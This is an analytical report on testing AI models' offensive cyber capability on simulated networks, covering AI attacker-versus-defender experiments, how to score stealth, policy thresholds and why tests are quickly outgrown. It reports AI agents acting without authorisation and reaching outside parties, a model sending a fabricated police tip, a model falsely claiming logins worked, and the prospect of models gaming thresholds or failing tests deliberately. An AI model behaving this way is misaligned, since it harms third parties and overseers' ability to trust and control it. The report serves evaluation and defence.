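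A small network gives a model less to search but also fewer chances of finding a mistake. The effect of cloud services is the hardest to judge. In a passage quoted by Help Net Security, AISI acknowledged that "a fully on-premises network is unusual today". A cloud provider probably maintains its systems better than the pump company maintains its own, but a single stolen login may give an attacker access to more systems.

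Nobody has measured the size of these effects, so an evaluator can't correct a completion rate for them. Some would be fairly easy to measure by changing one feature at a time. For example, AISI could add 200 neglected machines to Zero Energy and run GPT-6.2 Astra again. The model already completed 12 out of 12 runs, so the completion rate couldn't show an improvement, but the time per run would show whether the extra machines helped or hindered it.

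### Why speed matters once someone is watching

Researchers at RAND concluded from much simpler tests that evaluations need active defenders. In an earlier RAND study, people given eight hours and the chatbots available in August 2025 almost never solved the harder hacking puzzles. Sperisen and colleagues then gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in less than an hour with little guidance, for less than $20 in total.

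The RAND researchers argue that puzzles are now too easy to test AI well, and that ranges full of passive, vulnerable systems may soon be too easy as well. They therefore argue that tests should include defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They add that AI may also be strengthening defenders, which a test of attack alone leaves out. Their results are good evidence that the undefended puzzles had become too easy. But the study had no defenders, so it can't show how much difference they would make.

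A rough calculation suggests that the difference could be large. Suppose a security team takes D hours on average to notice and remove an intruder, and is equally likely to do so at any moment. An attack that needs T hours then finishes in time with probability

P(finishes before removal) = e^(−T/D).

If D is 24 hours (an invented figure), a run of 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy, has a 53 percent chance of finishing in time. A run of 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, has a 17 percent chance. Both models completed every run, yet the faster one would be about three times as likely to succeed against this team.

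The calculation is crude because it treats attacks that are easy to detect and hard to detect alike, and a model might be slower because it is more careful. Defenders may also notice an intruder but fail to remove it. Still, a completion rate from an undefended range almost entirely ignores how long an attack takes, which could determine whether it succeeds when a security team is defending the network.

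### Four kinds of defender

Sperisen and colleagues warn that tests with defenders are much more complex and expensive to build, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. These problems are more serious with some kinds of defender than with others.

The simplest kind of defender is software that only records alarms. It is the same for every model and doesn't interfere with the run, so the completion rate stays comparable with earlier results. One run shows both whether the model reached the objective and how many alarms it had set off by that point. But an alarm matters only if someone acts on it. The range also needs simulated employees who log in, send files and make mistakes, because in an empty network anything the attacker does stands out.

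The next step is a scripted response. The script might lock an account or disconnect a machine a fixed time after an alarm, such as 15 minutes in one set of runs and 24 hours in another. A second evaluator can install the same script and get the same opponent, apart from small differences in timing. But a script only reacts to alarms, whereas a human analyst who sees one odd login will use judgement and look for others. A model that worked out the rules could also stay just below the thresholds that trigger a response, so the evaluator should keep their exact values secret.

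Human teams are the most realistic defenders, but their performance is the hardest to repeat. They get tired, differ in skill, and learn the range as they go, so the tenth model would face a better-prepared team than the first. Twelve runs of 15.4 hours would also take one analyst about 185 hours, or more than four and a half working weeks. If human teams take part, the evaluator should assign models to them at random and hide which model is attacking. Some sessions should contain no attack, because real security teams don't know in advance when they will be attacked.

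AI defenders avoid the staffing problem, since an evaluator can run a dozen copies at once. But they add a second source of randomness, so the evaluator may need more runs to measure the completion rate as precisely. The attacker's score also depends on which defender it faced. An attacker that loses to a defender from December may still be better than one that beats a defender from June. The evaluator therefore has to use the same version of the defender for all comparisons, and a model with downloadable weights is best for this.

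With any of the four, the evaluator should also run the same model on the same range with no defender. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the defender stopped the attack or the model would have failed anyway.

### AI attackers against AI defenders

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 experiments in which an AI attacker and an AI defender worked on the same network at the same time. To test whether an AI attacker could imitate known state-backed hacking groups, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 play each of five groups in turn. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller model from Alias Robotics, where several of the researchers work.

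The defender had 30 minutes to secure the network before the attacker arrived, and then both worked for about five and a half hours. One range imitated a technology company with about 20 machines. The other, a military exercise, had about 15 machines split between a healthcare provider and a government agency, each behind its own firewalls.

| Range | Defender | Attacker's wins, as the researchers counted them | Machines taken over per run |
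|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 5 of 5 | 2 to 8, mean 4.6 |
| Company | alias2-mini | 5 of 5 | 6 to 12, mean 9.8 |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| Military | alias2-mini | 0 of 5, with one draw | 0 in four runs, 2 in the other |

The count of ten attacker wins on the company range and none on the military range slightly overstates the difference between them. The researchers' rule for a compromise requires control of the domain or at least three machines. The attacker took over two machines in one run on each range, but the researchers counted the company run as a win for the attacker and the military run as a successful defence. The company run doesn't seem to meet the rule, because the defender had confined the attacker to the two firewalls. In the military run, the attacker got through a gateway only after the defender's session had ended. If the company run were counted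 as a successful defence, the difference would still be large, with nine attacker wins out of ten on the company range and none on the military range.

Balassone and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks. The military range kept its parts well separated, so the attackers never got far past the outer edge. On the company range, they could move around once they had a foothold, and the security tools came with default passwords. In 8 of the 10 runs there, the attacker took over the defender's management software. Preparing for an attack helped more than watching for one. Two Opus defenders that changed the network's main passwords before the attack lost only 3 and 2 machines, while the defender that detected its attacker fastest, after about 8 minutes, lost 12.

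This is useful evidence that noticing an attacker does little good if the defender can't then stop it. It is weaker evidence about what stopped the attackers on the military range, because there were only two networks and they differed in several ways at once, so twenty runs can't show which difference mattered.

The time limit is a bigger problem. The same research group had earlier run an AI attacker on both ranges with no defender, and it needed about 4 hours for the company network and about 48, over several sessions, for the military one. An attacker limited to five and a half hours might well have failed on the military range even with no defender. The researchers reply that more time would not have helped, because the attackers had run out of new approaches and were repeating themselves. That may be right, but the undefended attacker did eventually get through. Undefended runs of the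 same length would show whether the defenders closed the remaining routes or the runs were too short.

In earlier experiments that included undefended runs for comparison, the group found that AI defenders reduced attackers' success by 0 to 55 percent. That range seems plausible given how the defenders behaved here. One caused five incidents itself by securing the network too aggressively, and another left a password in a file that the attacker then found. A real company would also have to count the hours its employees spent locked out of their accounts, which the experiments did not score.

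The defenders' half-hour head start is generous too, since real security teams often discover intruders who have been inside for days. Using AI defenders in real organisations may give a better picture of them. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a British government case study, describes work by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre to test frontier models in cyber defence across government.

### How to score stealth

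Balassone and colleagues measured stealth as the time from the attacker's first action to the defender's first alert or response. This is a sensible starting point, but evaluators need common rules for applying it before they can compare their results.

Runs in which the defender never detects the attacker have no detection time, and leaving them out makes the attacker look worse at hiding than it is. On the company range, defenders detected the attacker in seven of ten runs, after a median of about 35 minutes. Counting the other three as longer than any measured time raises the median to about 85 minutes. The paper's text reports three undetected attackers across both ranges, but its table shows four, one of them on the military range.

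False alarms distort the measure in the other direction. A defender that raises an alarm at random once an hour on average would "detect" half of all attackers within 42 minutes without learning anything about them. The evaluator should therefore let the defender watch the range for some time with no attacker present, count its alarms, and accept a detection only if the defender identifies an affected machine or account. These checks are especially important on ranges like these two, which already contained traces of simulated earlier intrusions.

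Time to detection alone is also a poor measure of damage. An alarm after two hours could come while the attacker is still on an office computer at the pump company, or after it has stolen the designs. An evaluator could report the share of runs in which the model reached the objective before the first valid detection, and the stage it had reached when it was detected. If the model reached the objective in 6 of 10 runs, and in 2 of those before any valid detection, the ordinary completion rate would be 60 percent and the undetected completion rate 20 percent.

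Evaluators have to tell the attacking model that stealth counts. The attackers in *Synthetic APTs* used none of the usual methods of concealment, even when they played groups known for using them. The detection times therefore reflect how Opus 4.6 behaved with one prompt and one scaffold, and a model that tried harder to hide might go undetected for much longer.

### The NCSC's reading of Zero Energy

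Range results usually lack an estimate of how many real networks a model could get through. The NCSC is better placed than most to make one, because it regularly sees how British organisations protect themselves. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, responded to the Zero Energy results in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

Haigh warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise well-defended organisations. He also wrote that it provides no evidence "that a model could evade a capable security operations team" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine).

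He warns that it is possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could autonomously compromise a proportion of UK enterprise networks. KBY Technologies reports that he singles out networks that fall short of Cyber Essentials, a government-backed set of basic protections, or of the Cyber Assessment Framework, which the NCSC designed mainly for essential services. He also points out that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones.

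The two statements are compatible, because when nobody is watching, a model that gets through a fairly secure network could probably get through a poorly secured one. The pump company may have nobody watching its network every night and weekend. But "a proportion" could mean 1 percent of networks or 40 percent, and the NCSC gives no figure. Its view is an expert judgement that combines the range result with knowledge of real networks, so it would be wrong to cite it as an AISI measurement.

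The NCSC also expects such attacks to be detectable. That is reassuring for a company whose team responds quickly, but much less so for one that leaves alerts unread over the weekend. Such a company is probably also more likely to lack the basic protections.

The safeguards on closed models may soon offer less protection too. Haigh expects open-weight models to have similar cyber capabilities during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that they trail the best closed models by four to six months. He advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to fix weaknesses in internet-facing systems within hours. The NCSC's job is to persuade organisations to improve their security, so it has a reason to stress urgency, but the advice would be sensible even if the models were somewhat weaker than Haigh thinks.

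### Real intrusions as a check on the ranges

Real attacks take place on networks with the defenders, users and clutter that ranges leave out. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions in each intrusion.

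At the time of the campaign in 2025, no model had completed The Last Ones, yet attackers were already using one to do most of the work in real intrusions. The range tested a model working alone, whereas the attackers could step in when theirs got stuck. They could also try 30 organisations and move on from the difficult ones. The campaign confirms that a completion rate of zero is poor evidence of safety when a skilled person is steering the model.

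It also confirms a weakness that evaluators see on ranges. Claude sometimes claimed that logins worked when they did not, or that public information was secret. The attackers had to check its claims, as evaluators do.

But the campaign can't confirm a completion rate. Even if Anthropic had reported exactly 3 successes in 30, the attackers chose the targets, outsiders can't inspect the targets' defences, and the AI had an unknown amount of human help. The public also hears only about attacks that someone discovers. Anthropic noticed this one because it happened on its own service, and could not have done so if the attackers had run a downloaded model on their own computers. Most of what outsiders know about the AI's role comes from Anthropic alone.

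Later incidents have similar gaps. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, some of which compromised systems or caused downtime. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the NCSC received more reports of such attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Part of the increase could be due to organisations looking harder for signs of AI or reporting attacks they would once have ignored.

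The NCSC found that the weaknesses involved were not new and that the AI tools gave attackers no abilities beyond those of ordinary criminals. But the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. They therefore fit the results from The Last Ones, where models exploit common weaknesses, better than those from Zero Energy, where models had to find their own route. The attacks don't show that attackers are unable to find their own route, since attackers don't need to do so when common weaknesses give them a way in.

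The attack that disrupted Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in late November is an even weaker check. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that AI tools appeared to have enabled it, but the government has not identified the tools, and its assessment is not a finished forensic finding. Until investigators establish what the AI did, the case can't support or contradict any range result.

The accidents at AI developers could be more informative. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 disclosed cases between July and October 2026 in which developers' agents took unauthorised actions during training or tests. About half reached an outside party, including Hugging Face. The developers know which model acted and what instructions it had, and they should have a log of what it did.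 They may also know how many other runs stayed within bounds. This information is usually unavailable after a criminal attack.

These cases show that models can affect real organisations without anyone directing them to do so, and that detection can be slow even when the developer holds the logs. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police that went undetected for 72 days. But the targets were accidental, and some of the models had been told they were in an offline simulation, so a model working for a determined attacker may behave differently.

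A better check would be an authorised test on a live network. A company could invite an evaluator to run a model against a limited part of its systems, tell only a few managers, and see whether its security team notices. Companies already hire human testers on these terms. For an AI model, the evaluator would also need a reliable way to stop the run at once, and the incidents of 2026 are a good reason to show that it works on a range first. Ten such companies would still be a small and probably unrepresentative sample, since those most willing to take part are likely to be better defended.

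## Common standards, capability thresholds and tests that become too easy

AISI, Irregular and the Fudan team each built their own networks and set their own conditions and definitions of success, so completed runs on different ranges can't be compared directly. Developers' safety policies also use terms, such as "hardened", that no range defines.

A common standard would solve much of this, but nobody appears to have published one for cyber ranges. Models now solve new ranges almost as soon as they open, so a standard would also have to remain useful after its original ranges become too easy.

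### What a standard would have to fix

| Element | A workable rule | What existed by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A family of ranges whose relative difficulty someone has measured | AISI's own ranges, one of which AISI and CAISI used together |
| Scoring | A secret value or state check, confirmed by the log | Two definitions of cheating, from AISI and CAISI, that differ |
| Conditions | A minimum token budget, safeguards off, a named scaffold | AISI's unfinished work on minimum informative budgets |
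| Number of runs | One valid success to show that a model can, at least 59 failures to rule out a 5 percent rate | No agreed minimum, though AISI has often used ten |
| Report | The same form for every test, including who saw the draft | No common form |

Government bodies have standardised some related areas. In July 2026 the standards agency NIST launched a programme that grades models on data only NIST holds (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). A cyber range could work the same way, with one body keeping the network secret and testing every model on it.

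In October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes five phases, from preparing for an incident to reporting it. These practices would help an evaluator contain a range test but don't cover how to score one.

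An international network of government AI institutes, which first met in November 2024, has run joint testing exercises, including one in 2025 that covered cyber tasks. These exercises are well suited to agreeing on scoring and test conditions, because participants can see how much their results differ on the same model.

### Putting two ranges on one scale

Exam boards write new papers every year and still compare candidates across years. One way to do this is to have some candidates sit both papers. The simplest version of the method assumes that each model has a single ability and each range a single difficulty, so that

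ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty,

where p is the completion rate. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The left-hand side is 0.41 for The Last Ones and −0.85 for Cooling Tower, which makes Cooling Tower about 1.25 units harder. A model that completes The Last Ones 30 percent of the time should then complete Cooling Tower about 11 percent of the time.

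The earlier checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs and never completed Cooling Tower. If it also had ten runs on Cooling Tower, that result is consistent with an 11 percent completion rate, which would produce no completions about a third of the time. But ten runs on each range are far too few to measure the difference in difficulty. The standard error of that difference is about 0.95 units, so Cooling Tower could even be the easier range. About 100 runs of the same model on each range would reduce the error to 0.3 units.

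The model that links two ranges must sometimes succeed and sometimes fail on each. Ideally its weights would be downloadable, so that nobody could withdraw or alter it. But the strongest open-weight models may be too weak for a range like Zero Energy, in which case the evaluator would need a closed model that its developer promises to preserve. The assumption that the ranges measure a single ability is also doubtful, since a model might be good at attacking office networks and poor at attacking industrial ones. Evaluators should therefore link ranges through several models from different developers.

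### The American benchmarking process

The United States has come closest to an official standard for attack capability, but most of it is secret. Its legal basis is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI models' cyber capabilities. They had to consult NIST and several White House officials.

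Through this process, the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence, so a bad result doesn't by itself allow the government to block a release.

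*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 3 August that the agencies had met the deadline. The benchmarks and the threshold are classified. The White House also did not publish the framework, which is unclassified, although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found it still unpublished in September. Neither the government nor the companies have to release results or say who took part, but Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted Astra and called the process "productive".

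Outsiders therefore don't know whether the process includes a cyber range. Thirty days would be long enough for a thorough range test. If each run lasted 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median on Zero Energy, the agencies could use four copies of the range to complete the 59 runs needed to rule out a 5 percent completion rate. Ruling out a 1 percent rate would take 299 runs and 19 copies.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other possible gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. It also notes that the order provides no new funding. According to a Politico report cited in Semafor's *View*, the vetting would cover only top-tier products from American developers, which would leave out Kimi K3.

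The process may also be less voluntary than it looks. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, writes that an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days while the agencies were drafting the framework. Developers that saw this happen to a competitor have a strong reason to cooperate.

### What to classify and what to publish

Keeping the test secret stops models from memorising it and attackers from learning which skills the government considers most dangerous. These are reasons to hide the test itself, but the White House has also withheld the threshold and the rules of the process.

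De Mooy proposes publishing the threshold but keeping the test secret. For decades, the American government has published the technical limits that trigger an export-control review, such as encryption key length, while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could similarly publish a rule requiring a review of any model that completes a hardened range without human help, and keep the range secret.

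Publishing a limit encourages companies to stay just below it. After the United States restricted exports of AI chips to China in 2022, Nvidia designed chips that fell just under the limits. A developer could in theory do the same by training a model to fail certain tests, but this seems harder with a secret range than with a chip specification, because the developer would not know which tests to fail.

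Semafor's columnist largely defends the secrecy. He thinks there is not much to hide yet, and that the real use of the framework is to give the government an early look at what is coming. This is plausible and would explain why the order focuses on access. But a process designed to inform the government does little to help anyone else check a developer's claim.

An evaluator can have its work checked without publishing it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors. They already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. The agencies would still make the final decision.

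The router error in Zero Energy supports this proposal. AISI's own review missed it, and the public learned of it only because AISI published an account of the test. A similar error in a classified range could go unnoticed for years. An assessor with security clearance could look for such errors without revealing the attack route to anyone else.

In the United States, CAISI, now called CAISSI, has stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026), and in August Congress began asking why. The centre has no permanent leader and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. By early September federal agencies also faced a lawsuit in connection with the testing framework, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026).

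One reasonable approach would be to publish the threshold, the scoring rule, the conditions, the number of runs and the result, and to classify the network and the logs. Outsiders could then see whether the standard had changed between one model's test and the next, which they can't do now.

### From a range result to a decision

A range result matters most when it triggers precautions. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a "High" and a "Critical" level for cyber capability. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

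- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and build working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets", given only a high-level goal.

In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra met one of them. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections, and on 1 September designated Astra its first Critical model. It then decided that the new safeguards were good enough to release the model, with only a group of testers getting access to the most advanced cyber capabilities at first.

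Testing a model on a cyber range with its safeguards off can help to decide whether it has crossed a capability threshold. Whether the developer may release the model depends on separate tests of the safeguards. If a model completes a range, that is therefore a reason for precautions, but the developer may still be able to release it.

Acting on "cannot rule out" is sensible because a false alarm causes a delay of a few weeks, while a missed crossing could do much more harm. Fixing in advance what result counts would be better still. For example, a developer could treat a model as Critical if it completes a hardened range with no planted attack path at least once in 12 valid runs. This rule would have a 93 percent chance of catching a model that completes the range in 20 percent of runs, but it would miss one with a 5 percent rate more than half the time. A policy meant to account for patient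 attackers would need more runs.

The evidence in OpenAI's announcement of the designation mostly concerns finding and exploiting software flaws, and the announcement doesn't mention a range. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI also built a private version from 20 recently disclosed flaws, on which Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

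This is strong evidence about discovery, but it only loosely matches the first condition. Two products may not count as "many" critical systems, and "expert-led" does not specify how much people helped. The browser result also goes further than Irregular's, in which an attack on a browser component succeeded only with the sandbox switched off. Irregular may have used harder targets or put less effort into elicitation, but this is difficult to determine without a shared definition of "hardened".

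### Does Zero Energy show that Astra is Critical?

In December, AISI said that its results on Zero Energy supported OpenAI's Critical rating of both Astra models. The range is mainly relevant to the second condition, and it tested some parts of that condition much better than others.

| Words in the definition | What happened on Zero Energy | Did the range examine it? |
|---|---|---|
| "end-to-end" | The models could reach internal services from the start, and runs ended at administrative control | Only the middle of the attack chain |
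| "novel" | The models found their own path and built their own tools, on systems without the newest updates | Largely |
| "hardened" | The network had strong separation of accounts, but some protections were off and nobody was responding | In part |
| "high level desired goal" | The models received an objective and no hints, but the objective named one account's secret | Largely |
| "targets" | The models attacked one network | No |

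"End-to-end" is the least supported part of the claim. An end-to-end attack on the pump company would start outside its network and finish with the attacker obtaining the designs. The router error meant that the models never had to break in from outside, and the test did not require them to take anything out of the network.

The word "novel" is easier to defend. OpenAI's definition refers to novel strategies, and a new combination of known weaknesses seems to qualify. A stricter standard, under which a path is new only if no attacker has used anything like it before, would exclude most human attackers too. To settle the matter, someone would have to compare the models' routes with published attacks and try them on an updated network.

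The goal on Zero Energy was also narrower than an instruction such as "steal the pump designs", which would leave the attacker to work out which account matters. The models had that information from the start. Help Net Security lists this among AISI's own caveats.

Errors that make a range easier make a success on it weaker evidence that a model has reached the Critical level, because models below that level become more likely to solve it too. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reader initially puts the probability that a model is Critical at 50 percent, and that a Critical model solves the range 95 percent of the time. If a weaker model would solve the range as designed 5 percent of the time, a success raises that probability to 95 percent. If the router error and the missing protections raise the weaker model's chance to 30 percent, a success raises it only to 76 percent.

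GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had assessed as High, failed every attempt, so the range did separate the two levels. This is limited evidence because the sample is small, with three models from one developer, and its strength also depends on how many attempts Sol made.

AISI's word "supports" is therefore fair, provided it is not taken to mean "establishes". If OpenAI is right about the first condition, the rating stands regardless of the range results. Those results would matter more if a developer claimed its model was below Critical, because success on Zero Energy would be a serious objection to that claim.

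### The same result under other policies

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that every member firm has published a framework that identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The frameworks don't all use the same criteria, so the same cyber-range result can lead to different decisions.

Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework set its cyber threshold at the point where a model helps attackers with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm. A run in which the model works alone is only indirect evidence of whether it has reached that threshold. Measuring how much better attackers do with the model than without it would be more relevant, but AISI did not do this for the Astra models.

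The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate, including the discovery of new exploit chains and large, hard-to-detect intrusions, but set no formal threshold for them. If a model had completed a range, Anthropic would have had a reason to look more closely, but the result would not have triggered a fixed set of precautions. OpenAI's policy is the easiest of the three to test on a range because it describes an attack that a model either carries out or doesn't.

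The Frontier Model Forum adds that firms have to weigh the benefits to defenders, since many cyber skills help both attackers and defenders. Two developers could therefore accept the same range result and use the same threshold but still disagree about who should have access to the model.

### How quickly ranges become too easy

No model had completed The Last Ones before April 2026. By May, a model had completed both of AISI's early ranges. AISI then spent five months on Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but a model solved it on first use. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, as Engadget reports.

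Other cyber tests also became too easy. In July, the strongest models in NIST's comparison achieved the most serious outcome on about half of ExploitBench's tasks, and less than six weeks later OpenAI reported Astra's perfect score. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports a claim by David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, that his agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Slater has some interest in the claim because he sells AI-based security testing, but the other results show a similar trend.

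A test is saturated when the best models pass it so often that it no longer tells them apart, so a first completion does not mean saturation. The Last Ones was still useful in the summer, when leading models completed it in 6 or 7 of 10 runs and Kimi K3 in only one. Zero Energy is closer to saturation, at least for the Astra models. A model with a true completion rate of 90 percent would complete 12 runs out of 12 about 28 percent of the time, so the completion rate can no longer show which of two very good models is better. It still separates the Astra models from Sol, and it may separate them from open-weight models for some time.

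Saturation also removes the most reassuring use of a hard range, which is to provide evidence that a model lacks some ability. Once every leading model passes, there are no failures to serve as that evidence, and evaluators need a harder range to find the models' limits.

The rate of progress explains why five months of building bought so little time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. If a range takes b months to build and should stay unsolved for another m months, its builders have to aim beyond current models by a factor of

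2^((b + m) / 4.7).

If the range takes five months to build, the factor is 2.1 for it to be hard enough on completion and 12 for it to last another year. A few months earlier, in November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 8 months, which gives a factor of 4.4 for the same 17 months. A builder who relied on that estimate would have made the range far too easy to last the year.

These factors are rough because AISI estimated the trend from short, self-contained tasks, not its ranges. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend, so the true factors may be higher. The router error also made Zero Energy easier, and nobody knows how long the intended version would have remained difficult.

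### Making tests last longer

Generating variants of a range is the cheapest remedy, but it doesn't make the range harder. A model with the skill to solve the original will probably solve the variants too. Variants can make an open range trustworthy for longer, because they stop a model from using a memorised solution.

A harder starting point can keep a range useful when it has become too easy. AISI plans an outside start for Zero Energy, which would add the stages that the models skipped and take much less work than building a new network. Weaker models could still start inside, so one range could test a wider span of ability.

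Engineers could also close each route that a model finds and run the test again. The number of rounds a model completes before failing would be its score, and the engineers would learn from its successes where the network was weak. Eventually they might close the last route, and after that any model would fail, however capable it was. The scores would be comparable only if every model were given the same sequence of networks.

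Active defenders would probably raise the difficulty most. In May, AISI said it was working on new ranges, improvements to old ones and active defences. Zero Energy still had nobody responding to the attack, so active defences are evidently taking longer than the other changes.

Neither Sol nor Astra solved any of FrontierCyber's Elite tasks, so the test can still measure improvement. Software makers also partly renew tests on real software when they fix old flaws and release new versions. OpenAI's private version of ExploitBench similarly uses flaws disclosed too recently for the model to have learned about them. These changes make results harder to compare over time, so the evaluator has to keep an old version or run an older model again.

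When models always complete a range, evaluators can also compare them by measuring time, cost and tokens, which still differ between the two Astra models on Zero Energy. AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens similarly keeps its short tasks useful for measurement. Without the cap, models would succeed so often that AISI could no longer calculate the length of task they can handle.

Evaluators will probably need several of these remedies at once, and it would help to have the next range ready before a model solves the current one. If a range takes five months to build and stays hard for only three, a single team will spend some time without a hard test, but two teams that start at different times could avoid most of the gap. Being able to share that work between countries is one of the better practical arguments for a common standard.

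### Outside checks in laws and accords

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing. The act's voluntary code of practice requires developers who follow it to assess the risk of cyber attacks, and generally expects them to involve independent evaluators. A range would be a natural way to meet these requirements, but the act doesn't name a range test and developers could use other tests.

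Illinois' SB 315 requires outside audits from 2028, so it has not yet produced one.

Six companies voluntarily signed the one-page White House accord of 29 September 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, third-party auditors, and an independent committee of the board. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and neither law firm mentions a cyber-range test.

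The accord's auditors would check whether a company's controls and detection systems work. That is useful, but a company could pass such an audit without anyone outside the company having tested how well its model can attack a network. To provide that evidence, a law or accord would have to specifically require an independent capability test with the safeguards off and a public statement of the test conditions. It would be better not to name a particular range, because models might solve that range before the requirement took effect.
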